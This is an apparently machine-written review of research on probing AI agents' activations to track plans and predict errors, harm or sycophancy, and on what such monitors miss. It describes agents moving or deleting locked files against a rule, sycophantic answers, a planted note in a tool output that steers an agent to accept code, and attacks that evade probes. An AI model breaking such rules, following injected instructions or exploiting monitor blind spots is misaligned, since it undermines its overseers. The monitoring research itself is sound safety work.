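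The researchers stopped each plan at a random step and added each possible next action separately, whether or not the rules allowed it. They ran each version through the model and averaged the activations over the added action's tokens. Linear probes then predicted whether the action was allowed and which facts would be true after it.

This method needs one probe for each fact. With five blocks there are 36 facts: whether the arm is empty; whether each block is on the table, in the arm or free to pick up; and whether each block is on top of each of the others. A problem with n blocks requires (n + 1)² probes, so ten blocks would require 121.

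From the middle layers onwards, the probes identified allowed actions almost perfectly, with an F1 score close to 1. F1 combines the share of actions labelled "allowed" that really were allowed with the share of allowed actions that the probe found. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because the rules forbade more than 90% of the actions and a probe that always answered "not allowed" would have been right more than 90% of the time.

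A probe detected with perfect accuracy whether the arm was empty, but probes did poorly on whether one block was on another, which is the kind of fact that defines the goal. Emami and colleagues suggest that uneven training data may be partly responsible. With five blocks there are 20 such facts, and at most four can be true at once. Relations between items in a coding plan are likely to be hard to probe too.

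High probe scores did not guarantee good planning. The researchers also tested models on problems with six to ten blocks, more than any problem in training. Models trained on random sequences of allowed moves never reached the goal, yet probes still did well at identifying the allowed moves from these models' activations.

The probes also found information that the models' outputs lacked. After training on optimal plans, the models ranked every allowed next action above every forbidden one in only 9% of the Blocksworld plans and 4% of the Logistics plans. A model trained this way can be expected to give a low probability to moves that are allowed but pointless, so these low percentages do not mean that its activations conflicted with its behavior. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models used the information that the probes found.

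### Readable information that the model does not use

A probe can score highly by learning the task itself rather than reading what the model has worked out. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word an arbitrary label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising which word went with which label. If a probe does nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence of what the model has worked out.

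A probe that passes this test has found real information in the activations, but only an intervention such as activation patching can show whether the model uses it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied both probes and activation patching to a very short plan, the choice of a rhyme. They gave models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and had them write a second line that rhymed, perhaps ending in "night". The rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break, so a model that planned ahead might already have chosen the word at the break.

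Linear probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word far better than similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, where the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. For the largest model in each family, the probe at the line break also clearly outperformed one at the first token of the new line. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

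The researchers then ran each model on a first line that ended in "fear" and copied its activations at the line break into the run whose first line ended in "fright". If the model relied on those activations, its second line should rhyme with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B this happened in up to 63% of attempts, depending on the layer. In every other model, including Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, the effect was close to zero.

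In most of those models, copying the activations of the rhyme word itself did change the rhyme. These models apparently got the rhyme from "fright" when they generated the rhyming word, even though a probe could read it at the line break. The line break may contain this information simply because attention there copies it from the nearby word.

Gemma-3-27B also relied on the rhyme word in its early layers, but around layer 30 the influence moved to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, units within a layer that each compute attention separately. Copying only what these heads had carried from the rhyme word changed the rhyme in 57% of attempts. The patching tests used just five pairs of lines, and at the most effective layer the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that Gemma-3-27B differs from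 the other models than of the exact size of the difference.

Patching can also miss information that a model uses. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids that called for different moves, then copied activations at a single layer from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. The agent's move did not change in any of 456 attempts. It did change when they copied activations at all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or just before the move. After a single-layer change, the model could still read the original grid from other layers and tokens.

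### A lock that has changed

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested probes on cases where the background job flips a lock, making the last value written in the transcript out of date.

The researchers tried to read the state of each lock in two ways. They added a question about the file to the prompt and compared the model's probabilities for "locked" and "unlocked" as the next word. They also trained linear probes on the activations at the last token before the agent's reply. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen locked file receives a higher "locked" score than a randomly chosen unlocked one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means locked files tend to receive lower "locked" scores than unlocked ones.

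| Method | Last written value still correct | Last written value outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B's answer, no reasoning | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B's answer, after reasoning | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Probes on Qwen3-8B | 0.83–0.97 | 0.47–0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's answer, no reasoning | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's answer, after reasoning | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to repeat the outdated value in its answers. The probes were no longer reliable, though their results were closer to chance than to being consistently wrong.

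Across all cases, the probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. With shuffled labels they scored 0.49, so memorisation does not explain the result. But a classifier that used only the words in the transcript, giving more weight to rarer ones, scored 0.77, and the difference could be due to chance. A rule that repeated the last written value scored 0.76.

Most files in this test had not changed since the last written value, so a probe could score well by detecting that value. A better test used pairs of histories that differed only in the lock's initial value, and then flipped the lock once in each. A probe that tracks the current lock should give a higher "locked" score to the history in which the file is now locked. The word-based classifier did this in none of the pairs, and the Qwen3-8B probes did it in 11% of pairs at layer 8 and 51% at layer 20. Without a flip,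 the same probes were right in 80–91% of pairs. The early-layer probes' scores evidently reflected the initial value in the text, and even the best later-layer probes did no better than guessing after a flip.

### The answer and the action use different activations

Even a correct reading may not reveal what the agent is about to do. To compare the model's answer with its action, Mouseli and Moayedi again used pairs of histories that differed only in a file's lock, this time with no later flip. They followed each history either with the question about the lock or with the marker after which the agent writes its command. They then copied activations from the locked version into the unlocked one and calculated

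R = (x_patched − x_unlocked) / (x_locked − x_unlocked),

where x is the model's score for "locked" or the log-probability that it moves the file. R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it reproduces the whole difference between the two versions.

The question's tokens carried most of the effect on the answer in the middle layers, with R up to 0.72 for Qwen3-8B and 0.75 for Qwen3.5-9B. Much of the effect on the action came from the history after the word that stated the lock, where R reached 0.57 and 0.39 respectively. That part of the history influenced the answer much less. An agent acting normally has no question about the lock in its context, so an answer about the plan can depend on computation that happens only when someone asks.

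The most accurate probe captured little of what influenced the answer. At the last token of the question, it detected whether the file was locked with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, but changing only the part of the activation it measured recovered at most 2% of the effect of patching the whole vector. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the average activations for locked and unlocked files, was slightly less accurate, but changing the part it measured recovered most of the effect. Researchers who choose a probe by its accuracy can therefore miss the information that the model uses.

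The agents also broke the rule when the lock's state was easy to read. When it acted without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked log file 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the last written value was "locked" and nothing had changed it since. In separate tests, the model's answers about such unchanged locks were nearly perfect. A supervisor who relied on those answers would have known that the file was locked, but not that the agent was about to move or delete it.

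### What a probe could report about plan.md

Just after the renaming agent rewrites step 4, a probe is best suited to predicting the agent's next action. With enough labelled examples, it might estimate whether the agent is about to run the script, edit a file or delete the failing test. The grid-world results suggest that this is easier than predicting the next five actions, although those results came from a model with only four possible moves.

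A probe that chooses from a fixed list of answers can report the exception for incoming messages only if someone included that exception in the list. When the plan is in the context, the supervisor can read it there, but it is harder to tell whether the agent will follow it. An accurate probe could help with that. However, the lock experiment suggests that a probe trained on ordinary transcripts might detect the wording of the old rule instead of predicting what the agent will do.

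Researchers could test for this with pairs of histories, one in which the agent revises step 4 and one in which it keeps it. Both histories would contain the wording of the old and new rules, so a classifier based on words alone could not tell them apart. If the probe still could, researchers could patch the activations to see whether the agent's next command also changes.

Such a probe also needs reliable labels. The text of plan.md shows which rule the agent wrote down, but the agent may not follow it. Its next command might only reopen rename.py, which is compatible with either rule. The researchers could label the earlier activations only after seeing the edited script, or even the changes it makes to the files.

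## Can activations be used to follow a plan from one model call to the next?

A probe gives a reading for one forward pass. To follow a plan through a long task, a monitor has to take readings at many model calls and work out how each reading relates to earlier ones.

To follow a plan, the monitor has to read the activations of new tokens, such as the last one before each action. The activations for the plan's own text stay the same while the scaffold only adds to the conversation, so a probe on the tokens of step 4 would give the same result long after the agent had dropped the step. The new tokens come at a different position and after a different history every time.

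Compaction can also change the plan's wording. If a summary turns "leave names in incoming messages unchanged" into "skip external payloads", a probe should treat the two as the same rule. But "skip external files" would be a different rule, even though only one word differs from the previous summary. And if the server keeps cached values from deleted text, the activations may still reflect a version of the plan that is no longer in the context.

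Even accurate probe readings from two model calls can be hard to connect. If the agent splits step 3 into two, the old step 4 becomes step 5, and a probe for the current step's number will give a different output for that step even though the step itself is the same. If the agent instead replaces step 4 with something else, the probe's output for step 4 will still be 4.

A general property, such as the risk that the next action is a mistake, does not have this problem because it means the same thing at every call. Most experiments on long runs have tracked such properties.

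### Replaying a run without its plan

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) measured how long a plan in the context continues to affect a model's activations. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, carry out tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. One such task might be to find an apple, heat it and put it on a table. They asked the model to list every physical action it would take before it took its second action, and the request and the plan then stayed in the conversation.

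Their method, replay pairing, compares two histories of the same run. History A is the full conversation. History B contains the same observations and the agent's same replies, but leaves out the request and the plan. Before each action, the researchers ran the model on both histories and saved the activations at the last token of the prompt. They discarded the action the model chose under history B, so both histories continued with the actions from A. If h_A and h_B are the activation vectors from the same layer, the contrast between them is

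1 − cos(h_A, h_B), where cos(h_A, h_B) = (h_A · h_B) / (‖h_A‖ ‖h_B‖).

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A contrast of 0 therefore means that leaving out the plan did not change the direction.

Before the plan, the contrast was below 10⁻⁸ because the two histories were identical. Over 80 tasks and 15 sampled layers, it averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. These averages correspond to angles of about 57 and 27 degrees. The first-action contrast was largest at layer 32 of 80, and the drop was similar for all six types of task. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the contrast also fell, from 0.382 to 0.068 on 20 tasks.

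A monitor of a live agent would have no history B, so Mehta and Datta tested whether a linear regression could predict the contrast from history A's activations alone. They used 1,360 activation vectors from layer 32, starting at the second action after the plan, and tested each regression on tasks outside its training data. The regression accounted for about 85% of the variation in the contrast (R² = 0.847), compared with 57.5% for a formula that used only the step number (R² = 0.575).

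So the activations contain information about the contrast beyond the number of steps that have passed. But the researchers chose layer 32 using all 80 tasks, including those they later tested on, and the simpler formula did not include the length of the history or anything about its text. The regression also predicts only how much difference the plan makes, not what the plan is, so "heat the apple" and "cool the apple" could give the same number.

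### Why the contrast falls

The two histories differ in more than the plan's content. History A is longer, so every later token is at a different position. It also contains an extra exchange of messages, which might affect the model regardless of its subject. A request for a poem, for example, might produce a similar contrast that fades just as fast. To isolate the effect of the plan's content, researchers would have to fill the gap in history B with unrelated text of the same length or with a shuffled plan. Mehta and Datta recommend such controls but did not run them.

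The agent's remarks can also put parts of the plan back into history B. After finding the apple, for example, the agent might write "next I'll heat it, as planned". Both histories include remarks like this from the second action onwards, so the contrast may fall because history B again contains some of the plan.

This is a bigger problem with reasoning models, which often restate the plan before each action. For a version of Llama trained to reason, the researchers deleted the earlier reasoning from history B. This created a contrast of about 0.02 at layer 32 even before there was a plan, because they had edited only one history. Deleting the reasoning from both histories removes that artefact, but also removes much more than the plan. They have only five such pairs, and no longer have the program that produced them.

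In Qwen3-32B, which reasons before acting, the contrast grew over the run instead of fading, reaching about 0.13 at the latest calls measured. That experiment covered only 15 tasks and had longer runs than the Llama experiment, so it does not show whether the model, its reasoning or the length of the runs caused the difference.

A fading contrast does not necessarily mean that the model has forgotten the plan. In history A, the plan is still in the context, where the model can attend to it whenever the agent needs the next step. History B never contained the plan, so the comparison cannot show what happens when a model loses one. The two vectors may also point in similar directions but differ in whatever determines the next action. A better test of forgetting would include the plan in both histories at first, then remove it from one.

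Mehta and Datta also looked for a warning sign in 31 runs that another language model judged to have strayed from the plan. The contrast fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first judged deviation. But the contrast usually falls after a plan, so this figure means little without a comparison with runs that kept to the plan.

### Keeping only the plan

In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta removed parts of the agent's history while it worked. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four policies.

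| What stayed in the context | Successful runs, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 85 (56.7%) |
| Instructions and the four latest messages | 33 (22.0%) |
| The same, plus the request for a plan and the plan | 31 (20.7%) |
| Instructions and the four latest messages, plus reminders when a probe signalled a need | 37 (24.7%) |

Removing old messages cut the success rate by more than half, and keeping the plan did not restore it. The reminders, about six per run, also made little difference. The plan might be to find an apple and heat it, but the deleted messages may have shown which cupboards the agent had already searched.

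This experiment cannot show how much the plan contributes, because no policy removed the plan and kept everything else. The second policy removed the plan together with most of the agent's actions and observations. The third put the plan back, but the model might have been unable to use it without those observations. The policies also left different amounts of text in the context. The differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance, and the researchers cannot estimate the uncertainty because they no longer have the results for individual tasks.

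Other attempts to use the contrast also failed. On 30 tasks where the agent kept its history, repeatedly inserting the plan changed the number of solved tasks by at most one. The researchers also added a vector to the activations at layer 32 to push them in the direction associated with the plan. The smallest push changed the success rate from 54.7% to 56.0%, a difference well within chance, and larger pushes lowered it slightly. The direction that separates the two histories may therefore have little to do with how the model carries out its plan.

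### Last token, mean or maximum?

A single model call can generate thousands of tokens. A monitor that reads only one token may miss something that was clear at an earlier one, so it needs to combine readings from several tokens.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) compared several ways to do this on seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The probes used activations from the user's prompt and the model's reasoning to predict whether the final response would be harmful. The table gives the average AUROC as a percentage, where guessing scores 50.

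| How the probe combined tokens | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 72.0 |
| Mean over all tokens | 91.3 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 92.5 |

The researchers tested each model with four kinds of training data, and the last-token probe did worst in all 28 cases. Its estimate of the probability of harm changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on where the reasoning stopped.

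The maximum can also give a running estimate. The probe first converts each token's activations into a shorter vector zᵢ. At token t, it then keeps the highest value so far in each entry,

z̄ₜ = max(z₁, z₂, …, zₜ),

and calculates a probability from the result. Chrabąszcz and colleagues call the sequence of these probabilities a probe trajectory. They describe its shape with measures such as its average, slope and variability, and train a second classifier on those measures.

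The second classifier helped most where the original probe was weak. The researchers tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the original probe scored below 70, the second classifier raised the score by an average of 21.7 points. Some of these gains may come from correcting a badly fitted probe, not from the order of the readings. One original probe scored 30.7, so reversing its predictions would have raised its score to 69.3.

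Predicting wrong answers to mathematics problems was harder. The original probes scored 66–76 on one set of problems and 31–76 on another. The most useful measures for harmful responses were of where the trajectory ended up, while those for mathematical errors were of how much it fluctuated. A second classifier trained on one set of problems often gave no improvement on the other. A way of combining readings that works for one property may therefore not work for another.

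For short outputs, activations at the last token can be enough to detect an error. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on tool calls from 18 open models, with 750 examples per model. The probes used only the final token of each call to predict whether the call contained an error, such as a missing parameter or a plausible but wrong value. In the main analysis, which left out models that made errors in 20% or more of their calls, AUROC was above 0.80 for most models and layers. It was about 0.06 higher on average for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about eight billion.

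The probes also worked on new kinds of error. For example, after training on wrong values and missing parameters, many could detect wrong data types and invented tools with an AUROC above 0.75, which suggests a fairly general signal of error. But the tasks did not include long contexts or conversations with several turns, and Yeats and colleagues did not compare the last token with a mean or maximum. Unlike the last token of a call, which comes after the whole call, the last token of a long reasoning trace may only complete a minor remark.

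*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) built small classifiers for 24 tasks on Google's Gemma-2-9B, using features that were either present or absent at each token. For each feature, an automatic procedure chose whether to test for its presence at the last token, at any token, or at two or more tokens. Of the features in the final classifiers, 61% were tested in one of the latter two ways.

### Learning from the whole sequence

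A monitor could instead use a trained network to combine the readings. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to predict whether the answer to a mathematics problem would be correct, using one reading per reasoning step from Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.77–0.78 for a classifier that used simple features of the text.

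To find where a failed solution went wrong, the researchers repeatedly restarted the model from different steps in it. Some solutions had a step, perhaps a sign error, after which the model almost never reached the right answer.

No single probe located this step better than a rule that guessed a late step using only the solution's length. For the smaller model, even a probe trained to find the step failed to beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe trained to estimate the chance of success from each step, and it did worse than the rule. A monitor for the renaming agent might likewise detect that the run has gone wrong without finding the call where the agent abandoned step 4.

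### A few tokens among a million

Long contexts make the choice between mean and maximum more important. If a harmful request takes up 500 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes less than 0.06% of a simple average. The maximum does not dilute the request, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If the probability of a false alarm is p at each of n tokens, and the tokens are independent, the probability of at least one is

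1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million and n is 900,000, this is about 59%. The real figure would differ because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the calculation shows why a rule that works on short prompts can fail on long ones.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into both problems at Google DeepMind. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. The long test prompts had requests before, after or among large collections of code, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested the probes on conversations that began harmlessly and gradually turned into attacks.

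| How the probe combined tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long, harmless prompts | Gradual attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Weighted mean, with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Highest single-token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Highest weighted mean over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
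| Weighted mean, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

Kramár and colleagues chose the highest ten-token mean for further experiments. It avoided most of the dilution without reacting to every isolated token. Training the weighted mean on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive. The researchers set each probe's alarm threshold on short prompts, which may have made some methods look worse on long ones.

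The last column is more relevant to an agent's plan, because the evidence builds up over several turns. The chosen probe missed more than a quarter of these gradual attacks. The two methods that missed the fewest had many false alarms, and the highest running average flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. A probe with a ten-token window may still use information from earlier turns, since attention can bring it into the current activations. But the probe can detect a gradual attack only if that information is there and the probe was trained to recognize it.

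These probes have informed the ones Google uses in Gemini. The published tests covered only what users sent to the model, so they do not show how well the probes would work on an agent's own reasoning and tool calls.

### Error risk over a whole coding run

A monitor also has to combine its readings across model calls. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compares the mean, minimum, first-turn and last-turn values as summaries of an agent's confidence, which it measures using only the tokens of each action. A monitor can also use a separate probe for each step, as in *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which predicts success or failure from activations at the last token of the run so far. The probe for step 12 then doesn't have to work at step 3, but training it requires enough runs that reach step 12.

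*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studied 22,714 runs in which two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, tried to fix problems in real software. After every edit, the researchers saved and tested the program. Linear probes then predicted from the agent's activations whether the current version passed all the tests. The highest AUROC on problems not in the training data was 0.83 for Qwen3.6 and 0.73 for Laguna.

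The researchers also trained probes to predict whether the program would pass after a given number of further steps. For Laguna, AUROC fell from about 0.77 for the current version to 0.55 for the version 25 steps ahead on one benchmark, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on another. Silva and colleagues call this a "latent programming horizon" of about 25 steps and interpret it as a sign that agents anticipate programs they have not yet written.

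A simpler explanation is that a probe can recognise difficult tasks, which lets it predict failure many steps ahead even if the model has no plan for those steps. Keeping the test tasks out of the training data does not prevent this, because the probe can also recognise difficulty in new tasks.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In one example, an agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates gets an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score. In a dataset of 80,036 runs, a predictor of this kind had an overall AUROC of 0.945 without using any information from the run it was scoring.

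The researchers then compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. They used some of Silva and colleagues' runs and trained linear probes on activations after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. Early in a run, these probes and other monitors scored only about 0.50–0.55. The researchers estimate that a monitor would need to score 0.84–0.93 for stopping unpromising runs early to save a worthwhile amount of computation.

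Prediction improves as the run continues. In the dataset of 80,036 runs, a predictor that used the agent's visible behavior scored 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after twenty, again within the same task. The weak early results also concern whether the whole run will fail, while Silva and colleagues' main probes concern whether the current program works, so the weak results do not rule out a real signal about the current program. Researchers could find out how much of the 25-step horizon reflects a plan by repeating the prediction using only attempts at the same task.

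### From error risk to the content of a plan

A probe can be useful even if it doesn't identify a specific plan item. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that predict, before each action, whether the agent needs a tool and whether the action's risk is low, medium or high. The risk probe might give a high reading when the renaming agent is about to delete the failing test, but it would not show whether the agent still intended to follow the exception for incoming messages afterwards.

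Other probes can help determine whether a step has worked. *Claim Laundering* (2026) examines cases where an agent's record lists its last action as successful, whether or not it was. Linear probes distinguished real successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.74–0.79, which was 0.16–0.24 higher than that of the model's own score for whether the action had taken effect. Such a probe could still miss a file that rename.py skipped before printing "done". The probes were also sensitive to their training data. Those trained on artificial examples had an AUROC of only 0.63 on descriptions of real phone screens.

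Neither probe would have to detect step 4 after a summary had reworded or renumbered it. To test whether a probe can do that, researchers could prepare pairs of runs that differ only in whether the plan includes the exception for incoming messages. After the agent had taken the same several actions in both runs, they would shorten both contexts and reword, move and renumber the plan in each. They would train the probe only on activations from before these changes, then test whether it could tell the two plans apart afterwards.

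The test would also need pairs in which the wording changes but the rule stays the same, since a probe that reacts to any change in the text would fail on those. In some runs, the model should abandon the exception while its text remains in the context, to check that the probe is not just detecting the written rule.

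## Do activations tell a monitor more than the transcript does?

Suppose a probe can still recognise the exception for incoming messages after a summary has reworded it. The supervisor might have found the same exception by reading the summary. To show that activations add anything, researchers need a text baseline, a predictor that gets only the transcript. The transcript can go to a different model or back to the model that wrote it, so a monitor of the renaming agent has three possible sources:

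- another model's reading of the transcript;
- a second reading by the agent's own model, for example in a new conversation; and
- the activations of the original run.

If the agent's own model interprets the transcript more accurately than an equally capable outside model, its weights must contain information about its behavior that the outside model cannot infer, such as which facts it has learned. If a monitor using the activations from the original run is more accurate still, the exact context in which the model acted must matter, and some of that context must have been missing when the model reread the transcript.

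The weights and the exact tokens fully determine the original activations, except where the server has kept cached values from deleted text. Activations can still be useful because the network has already done work that a reader of the text would have to repeat. But a monitor that reads activations may also outperform a text reader because its builders trained it on thousands of labelled examples and gave the text reader only a question.

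### Which text?

Leaving out part of the transcript also makes a text baseline look worse than it should. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk, inserted errors into single steps of correct runs, and had a 14-billion-parameter model judge the results. Four kinds of error left the agent's final reply unchanged. Given only the user's request and that reply, the judge flagged 34–76% of the runs with these errors, depending on the kind, and flagged the original, correct runs equally often because its input was identical.

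When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these errors and none of 100 correct runs. If an activation monitor had beaten the judge without that instruction, the result would have been very little evidence that activations contain information the transcript lacks.

### Does a model know itself better?

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used either that model's activations at the end of the question or those of another model of similar size. Over all questions, probes on the model's own activations did little or no better than probes on the other model's.

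However, both models succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success. On questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues think the factual advantage comes from each model's retrieval of what it has memorised. An agent's plan depends more on its instructions and tool outputs, so there is less reason to expect the same advantage there.

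*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for predictions of behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data to predict how edits to a prompt would change one model's behavior. Neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Belinda Li and others had earlier found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task about planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that broader tasks may need more training data before it appears.

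### One model, four versions of the context

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the context in which a monitor received the transcript. They did not test a reader from another model.

Their first task concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A model read a forum post whose author asked whether they had been in the wrong, followed by a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and answered A or B without writing out its reasoning. The researchers also gave the model each post without the hint. They kept only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, so the monitor had to decide whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. They used four open models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters.

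In the second task, a simple agent used a tool to retrieve a proposed code change and then accepted or rejected it. The tool's output contained a planted note with a claim that a human had already approved the code and an instruction to accept it. For each change the agent accepted, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected it without the note.

Each monitor was an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researchers trained while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Where the model would normally multiply an input vector h by a weight matrix W, the adapted model computes

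h′ = (W + mₜ(α/R)BA)h.

Here A and B are learned matrices, R is their rank (1 in the main experiments), and α is a scaling constant. The switch mₜ is 0 at every token of the original interaction and 1 afterwards, so the monitor cannot affect what it observes. After the interaction, the researchers add a question, such as whether the answer would have changed without the hint, and the adapted model answers yes or no. It can attend to the cached keys and values of every earlier token at every layer, while most probes read a few tokens at one layer.

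The researchers added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's residual stream in some runs and subtracted it in others, to check that such a monitor can detect something absent from the text. The monitors learned to distinguish the two kinds of run.

The researchers then prepared three altered versions of each interaction:

- The paraphrased version reworded the post or the agent's instructions but kept the model's answer.
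- The serialised version packed the whole exchange into one user message, with tags around each part.
- The third version kept the wording and layout but began with a system prompt explaining that a replay followed.

They trained a separate monitor on each version, using the same settings and the labels from the original run. The table gives the AUROC on the sycophancy task, averaged over five training runs for the trained monitors.

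| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased version | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, serialised version | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original version | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

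A second reading recovered nearly everything when it kept the exact words. The original version scored 0.004 to 0.014 higher than the best altered version, and for Gemma-4-12B that difference could be due to chance. Rewording the post lowered the score much more, by 0.067 to 0.102.

Only the two smaller models produced usable results on the code changes, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly everything. Monitors of the original version scored 0.94 for Qwen3-14B and 0.80 for Gemma-4-12B, about 0.01 above monitors of the version with the added system prompt. The serialised version did worse by 0.036 and 0.053, but it also left out the instructions for using the tool, which may explain some of the loss.

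Even the "original" monitors read a cache that the researchers had recomputed from the exact saved tokens, not the cache from the live run. When the researchers tested the live cache with Qwen3-14B, the results were almost identical. So the small advantage comes from having the same context, and a provider with the weights and the complete input could get that advantage after the run.

### The answer margin

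The second row of the table comes from a much simpler method. The answer margin compares the probabilities that the model gave its two possible answers:

log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer).

If the model only slightly preferred the hinted answer, it would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. This calculation uses only the output probabilities, which a provider could save with each call, so it needs no activations or trained monitor. For Qwen3-32B, the calculation did about as well as the best altered version.

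It was less reliable on the code changes. It scored 0.56 for Qwen3-14B, barely better than guessing, and 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B, slightly above the trained monitor, though that difference could be chance. It would also be hard to apply to the renaming agent, because the agent's decision about incoming messages is spread over the many tokens of a script, and no single pair of probabilities corresponds to that decision.

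### When a rewording changes the answer

In about 13–17% of the sycophancy test cases, rewording the post changed the correct label, because the model would have given the hinted answer without the hint under one wording but only with the hint under the other.

Every method did worse on these cases, especially the answer margin, whose AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the remaining cases. Monitors of the original version did best for all four models, often with a larger lead than on the full test set. Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know why. The model may be nearly undecided in these cases, so small details of the context determine its answer.

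Each test set had only about 130 to 170 such cases, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The researchers also had to run the reworded post without the hint to find these cases, and anyone who can do that can run the original post without the hint and learn the answer directly. The cases are still useful for research because they suggest that an average over all examples can hide when the original context matters.

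The original context also helped with prediction. In a further test on Qwen3-14B, monitors read a conversation that contained no hint and predicted whether a given hint would have changed the answer. As before, those that read the original version did better than the rest.

### From one letter to an agent with files

The agent in this study made one tool call and answered with one letter. It wrote no reasoning and kept no notes, and nothing outside its context changed while it worked. The result could be stronger or weaker for agents that differ in these ways.

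Activations might have less of an advantage over the transcript when an agent writes out its reasoning. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments, the reasoning trace largely determined the next command, and anyone reading the transcript could see that trace.

Compaction might increase activations' advantage. A supervisor's log of a long run often differs from the model's input. For example, it may lack the system prompt or still contain tool results that the server deleted. Pasting that log into a new conversation resembles the serialised version, which lost little. But if the supervisor has only a summary of the early steps, the text is more like the paraphrased version. A summary also leaves things out, so the loss could be larger than the 0.07–0.10 that rewording caused. Nobody has measured this on an agent that works for hours.

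In the file-lock experiment, a classifier that used only the words in the transcript did about as well as the probes. This experiment was closer to an agent's situation because the locks changed during the run.

### Asking a second model to describe the activations

Training a monitor for every question takes a lot of work, so some researchers use a second language model to describe activations in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), on questions such as which currency a country uses. For Llama-3.1-8B, LIT answered 64% correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also answered 64% correctly when given only the text. Ministral-8B did better with the text alone than with either method.

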